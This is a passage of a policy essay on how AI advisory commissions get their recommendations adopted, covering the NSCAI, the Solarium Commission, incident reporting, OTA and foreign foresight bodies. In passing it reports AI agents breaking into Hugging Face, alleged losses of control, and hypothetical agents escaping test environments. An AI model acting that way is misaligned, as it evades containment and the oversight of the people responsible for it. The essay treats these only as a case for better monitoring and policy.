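Two people who agree the deal has a 50% chance of lasting could therefore reach opposite conclusions about signing it. If the deal collapses, the AI Futures Project's remedy is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists among the ways to keep AI progress reversible. As the name suggests, it would threaten the computing hardware needed for a race. That might discourage cheating, but it would also give each country another reason to fear an attack.

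Open-weight models are another source of real conflict. Marsh's equipment would restrict data centres to models on an approved list, which is close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The list would also provide much less protection if anyone could download a highly capable model and run it on unregistered chips.

A preset trigger for changing policy could narrow this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself. The group could recommend allowing open releases until independent testers find that AI is doing most AI research without human help, and then pausing releases of the most capable models while the government reviews the policy. The testers would have to examine models before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

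## What happens to the advice

An advisory group can recommend audits, incident reports and triggers for new rules, but others have to put them in place. One of the main complaints about congressional commissions is that decision-makers mostly ignore their recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions. Governments carried out about half of the recommendations from commissions that the executive branch set up in response to a crisis, but only about 31% when there had been no crisis, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

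Groups that study the long-term future of AI usually start without a crisis. The Super Intelligence Force is an exception, because Trump announced it less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Tama thinks a narrow subject also helps a group get its advice adopted, and the Force has to cover everything from banks to the water supply.

### Five steps from report to action

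1. The sponsor has to want the advice. Congress often creates a commission to distance itself from an unpopular decision, according to Brookings, a think tank. In that case, members may be content for the report to go no further.
2. Somebody has to give the job to a named official or committee. The senators' roadmap of 2024 didn't do this for its advice on AGI.
3. The official needs staff and money. Congress can create a programme in the yearly defence authorisation act, but it has to pay for the programme through a separate appropriations act.
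4. Some advice needs a new law or regulation. Most bills fail, so supporters try to add their proposals to the defence act, which Congress passes every year. Basumallik and colleagues found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. This works better for advice about weapons than for advice about wages.
5. Somebody has to check later whether the measure works and still exists, because a new administration can close an office or leave its posts empty.

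A recommendation with a 79% chance of passing each step has a 31% chance (0.79⁵) of passing all five, about the same as Tama's figure for commissions without a crisis. Raising the chance at each step to 87% would raise the overall chance to 50%. A group can therefore improve its advice's chances considerably by doing some of the later work itself, such as drafting the bill or finding an agency willing to take the job.

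### The National Security Commission on AI

The defence act for fiscal 2021 included 19 of the commission's recommendations, according to Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, in The Batch's newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). This is the best available count of the commission's successes, but Rigler had an interest in a high number, and the count doesn't give a success rate without the total number of recommendations. The act became law two months before the commission's final report, so all 19 recommendations came from its earlier advice.

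The evidence on the final report is less exact. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik got nearly a dozen of its proposals into the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Lamberth, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, found several of the proposals in the final law but had hoped for stronger measures to recruit talent and more investment in research infrastructure (Lamberth 2021).

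The commission did well partly because it had influential allies in Congress. Langevin and Stefanik, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House subcommittee responsible for military technology, had led the effort to create it, MeriTalk reported. Unlike many other groups, which disband once they publish, the commission also stayed open for about six months after its report to help the White House, Congress and the Pentagon plan what to do, according to Defense Daily.

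Its expensive proposals did much worse. In the autumn of 2023, its former director was still asking senators for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and for a national computing resource for researchers (Bajraktari, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). Federal agencies were then spending roughly $3 billion a year on this research. The armed services committees can change an official's reporting line alone and at almost no cost, but a tenfold increase in research spending needs the agreement of members who may prefer to spend the money on something else.

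Even the cheap reforms didn't always last. In the fiscal 2021 act, Congress gave the head of the Pentagon's AI centre a direct line to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The office that replaced the centre kept this access until 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office under the research and engineering chief. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), some analysts warned that the change could sideline the Pentagon's AI work, while a senior official in the office said it would help them move faster. The original reform would still be counted as a success if success were measured by laws enacted.

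Congress did require the Secretary of Defense to respond to the commission. Under a provision reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, he had to say each year which of the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon he would carry out, when, and with what resources, and to justify each refusal. This is a good model for an AI futures group because it makes officials explain inaction. But the duty lasted only two years and ended in December 2023, before the commission's 2025 target for having the armed forces ready for AI.

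### A more successful commission, and its losses

No crisis prompted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported in March 2020, but Congress and the executive branch adopted its advice unusually quickly. Its members included four sitting members of Congress and four people from the executive branch, so the government already knew the proposals when the report came out. Its staff also turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. FDD credits much of the success to this preparation, along with luck. The luck was that when the pandemic disrupted lobbying, congressional staff needed material for the defence act and the commission's drafts were ready.

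Counts of the commission's success vary, even within the same organisation. FDD (2020) expected Congress to adopt 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the fiscal 2021 defence act, but its later memo put the number of provisions at 22. In that memo, FDD also claims that three-quarters of the commission's recommendations have been implemented. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), which the commission's successor project published in the same month as the memo, puts full implementation of the original 82 at 35%, or about 70% including those "nearing implementation".

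The fully implemented share had been 48% a year earlier. Among other reversals, the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that she was closing a centre that gave companies classified briefings on cyber threats. The drop is more believable because Montgomery used to run the commission and had good reason to grade it generously.

His grades also measure official action rather than results. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress passes a law, the President issues an order or someone takes another definitive step. An AI group using the same standard could count incident reporting as implemented on the day a law passed, even if no company ever filed a report.

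### Incident reporting, from 2023 to the Super Intelligence Force

In November 2023 NAIAC recommended that the government monitor AI risks better by collecting reports of adverse events, which are incidents where a product already in use causes harm or could have done so. American regulators already collect such reports about medicines. If several hospitals reported that the same AI system had missed the same kind of tumour, officials could spot the pattern before any one hospital did.

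President Biden had ordered something similar for health care a few weeks earlier, in an executive order with more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill on reporting AI incidents and security flaws, but it didn't become law. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged agencies and companies to share information about AI vulnerabilities but didn't create a general duty to report.

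California went further that September, passing a law that requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, though it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Going into 2026, the federal government still relied mainly on companies to report voluntarily.

Since October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force has been responsible for considering a federal duty to report security incidents. This duty would be narrower than the one NAIAC proposed, since a missed tumour wouldn't count as a security incident. Hindustan Times reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to financial regulators' risk management models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has asked whether the Force will produce real protections or only good publicity.

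The recommendation seems to have stalled partly because NAIAC had nobody to give it to who could fully carry it out. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) explains that the committee advises the President and the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. The President could ask agencies to collect reports, but a general duty on companies would need Congress. In the same paper, NAIAC names a clearer recipient when it asks the US AI Safety Institute to test for both near-term and long-term risks. But the administration renamed the institute and changed its mission about a year later. A group can reduce this risk by asking Congress to require a specific function by law, such as testing frontier models, whichever office does the work.

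Earlier reporting might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not have reported an attack it hadn't yet noticed. But if OpenAI had reported the other losses of control that California's lawsuit alleges, officials could have asked about containment sooner.

### A responsible-AI office with three employees

The Pentagon created its Responsible AI Division to help the armed forces use AI safely and lawfully. Oliverio reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. Both figures come from a GAO audit published on 14 October.

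The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, so each of the three employees would have to look after about 100. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The Pentagon's principles also come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, so an overworked manager can more easily postpone applying them.

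A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. If staff have to cancel meetings to deal with today's AI, they are unlikely to find time for advice about systems that don't exist yet. The Pentagon's AI futures committee may well recommend ways for people to override more advanced AI, but after the committee closes, somebody would have to test those methods and train officers to use them.

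The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

Agreement hasn't led to much action before. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI wanted posts reserved for people with certified technology skills, according to its *Chapter 2*. The Pentagon can't easily do that when it doesn't know which of its employees work on AI. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon put someone in charge of finding out, and in August 2024 the Pentagon sent GAO a plan. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026).

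### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a permanent staff for this kind of work. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. OTA's staff drafted each study and sent it to outside reviewers. A panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject helped the staff but didn't have to agree with the result.

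OTA usually set out several policies and their likely effects rather than recommending one. This helped it work for both parties, but left members of Congress to choose a policy and find the votes. OTA had produced about 750 studies by the time it closed. A 1985 study of information technology research included AI among its case studies.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. In 1995 they stopped funding OTA, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies took too long and repeated work available elsewhere. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because of its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it.

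The Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended that Congress revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Ma and Montgomery report that Congress still relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service, and they consider both inadequate for complex questions about cybersecurity. Opponents of a revival reply that GAO expanded its technology team in 2019 and that a second office would duplicate its work. Supporters say that auditing, GAO's main job, is different from studying technologies that nobody has deployed yet.

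The supporters have a good case for more expertise, but OTA's old method would be too slow for AI. Its major studies often took 18 months or more. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. A revived office would need to publish short updates between its long reports, and its staff would have to be willing to correct themselves in public.

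### Foresight in four other countries

Finland, Singapore, New Zealand and Canada have each tried to connect foresight to government decisions.

| Body | Who has to respond | Work on AI | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | The government reports on the future once in each parliamentary term, and the committee replies | Included in a 2018 study of 100 emerging technologies | A regular debate between ministers and parliament, but few decisions that anyone can trace to it |
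| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Nobody by law | Included in its work on technologies that could change Singapore | Close to senior officials, but much of the work is private |
| New Zealand's long-term insights briefings | The minister has to present each briefing to parliament | Departments choose their own topics, so none has to cover AI | The public can read them, but there is little evidence of changed decisions |
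| Canada's Policy Horizons | Nobody by law | Included AI running "wild" in its 2024 list of possible disruptions | Officials use its material, but its effect on policy is hard to show |

The Finnish committee, made up of members of parliament, began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. It rarely handles bills, so it has little direct power, but the government has to present its long-term view in writing, and politicians from several parties examine it. Some of those politicians later become ministers, which may spread the habit of thinking ahead, an effect that counting laws would not measure.

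Singapore's centre works inside the Prime Minister's Office, close to the officials who plan policy across ministries. It doesn't need a formal response if decision-makers helped with the work. However, the same party has governed Singapore since before independence, so the centre has never gone through a change of ruling party.

Under New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020, the head of each department had to produce a briefing at least every three years, independently of ministers, and consult the public on the topic and the draft. These rules protected officials who raised an unwelcome subject. But a department could choose a safe subject, and nobody had to change a policy in response to the briefing.

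Policy Horizons has more freedom to explore strange possibilities because it doesn't speak for the government, but ministers can ignore it for the same reason.

A US group could combine Finland's duty to answer with New Zealand's independence from ministers. To find out whether the work had any influence, Congress could ask each department to name one spending decision it changed because of the group's advice and explain why. Some departments would exaggerate, but auditors could check their claims against the budget.

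### Political obstacles

House members face an election every two years and presidents every four, so they can leave advice about 2040 to their successors. Requiring a response by a deadline makes the advice harder to ignore. But if Congress demands too many reports, officials stop putting much thought into each one. The number of reports the Pentagon must send Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, more than five for every working day, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, who sits on both the Force and the Pentagon's AI committee, says AI can draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200 hours.

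Officials can also miss deadlines without much consequence. Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons testing office 60 days to report on how a reorganisation had affected its work, but the office had not done so as of May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. A required response would work better if it covered only a few recommendations and a senior official had to defend it at a public hearing.

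Voters are also reluctant to pay now for benefits that come later. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in future damage. An AI advisory group could ask for a small first step, such as training 20 inspectors, and recommend larger spending only once a specified condition is met.

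Congress has occasionally arranged for advice to take effect unless it objects. Commissions on closing military bases gave the President a single list, which he could accept or reject only as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list, so no member could save a local base alone. CRFB's *It’s (Still) Time for a Bipartisan Fiscal Commission* cites these commissions as an example of advice that the government carried out in full. The method worked because most members already agreed that some bases had to close. Members have no such agreement on limiting AI, but the method might suit a narrower task, such as updating the threshold at which a law on frontier models applies.

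A change of administration can undo years of work. In 2020 the Solarium Commission prepared a handbook to explain its advice to the incoming administration before new officials set their priorities. A law is harder to undo than an executive order, and permanent staff can remember why a policy exists, but OTA had both and still closed. An organisation outside government can at least track whether the advice is followed, as the Solarium Commission's successor does by grading progress each year.

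A warning that prevents harm can later look like a mistake. Programmers warned that many computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, because countries such as Italy that had prepared much less also had few serious failures. But those countries benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere.

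An AI group can make its warnings easier to judge by recording in advance what it expects to happen with and without action. It should also ask for counts of near misses. If agents escaped from their test environments 80 times in the year before a new safety rule and five times in the year after, with a similar number of tests and equally good monitoring, officials would have some evidence that the danger was real and that the rule helped. If the rule took effect at some companies before others, officials could also compare companies with and without the rule over the same months.
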